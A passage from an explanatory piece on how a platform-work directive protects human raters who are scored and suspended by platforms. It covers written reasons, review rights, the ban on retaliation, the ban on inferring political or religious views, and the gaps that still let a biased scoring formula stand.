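- **Reasons.** The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
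- **Review.** The rater can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the rater's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.
- **No retaliation.** The platform can't dismiss someone for using these rights.

These rules apply even if the score only supports a manager's decision. They may also apply when a platform stops sending work to a low-scoring rater without closing their account, since the definition of automated decisions includes access to assignments. The courts may have to decide whether this is as harmful as a suspension and so needs a human decision.

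The directive also forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to infer someone's political opinions or religious beliefs from personal data. This could complicate grouping raters by their answers to tell careless raters from dissenters, if the groups amount to guesses about politics or religion.

These rules don't guarantee accurate scores, because a platform can disclose a biased formula, have a manager approve the resulting decision and send the reasons on time. The ban on retaliation covers complaints and the use of rights under the directive, but not flags on confusing items, so a platform could keep counting flags as errors as long as it told raters.
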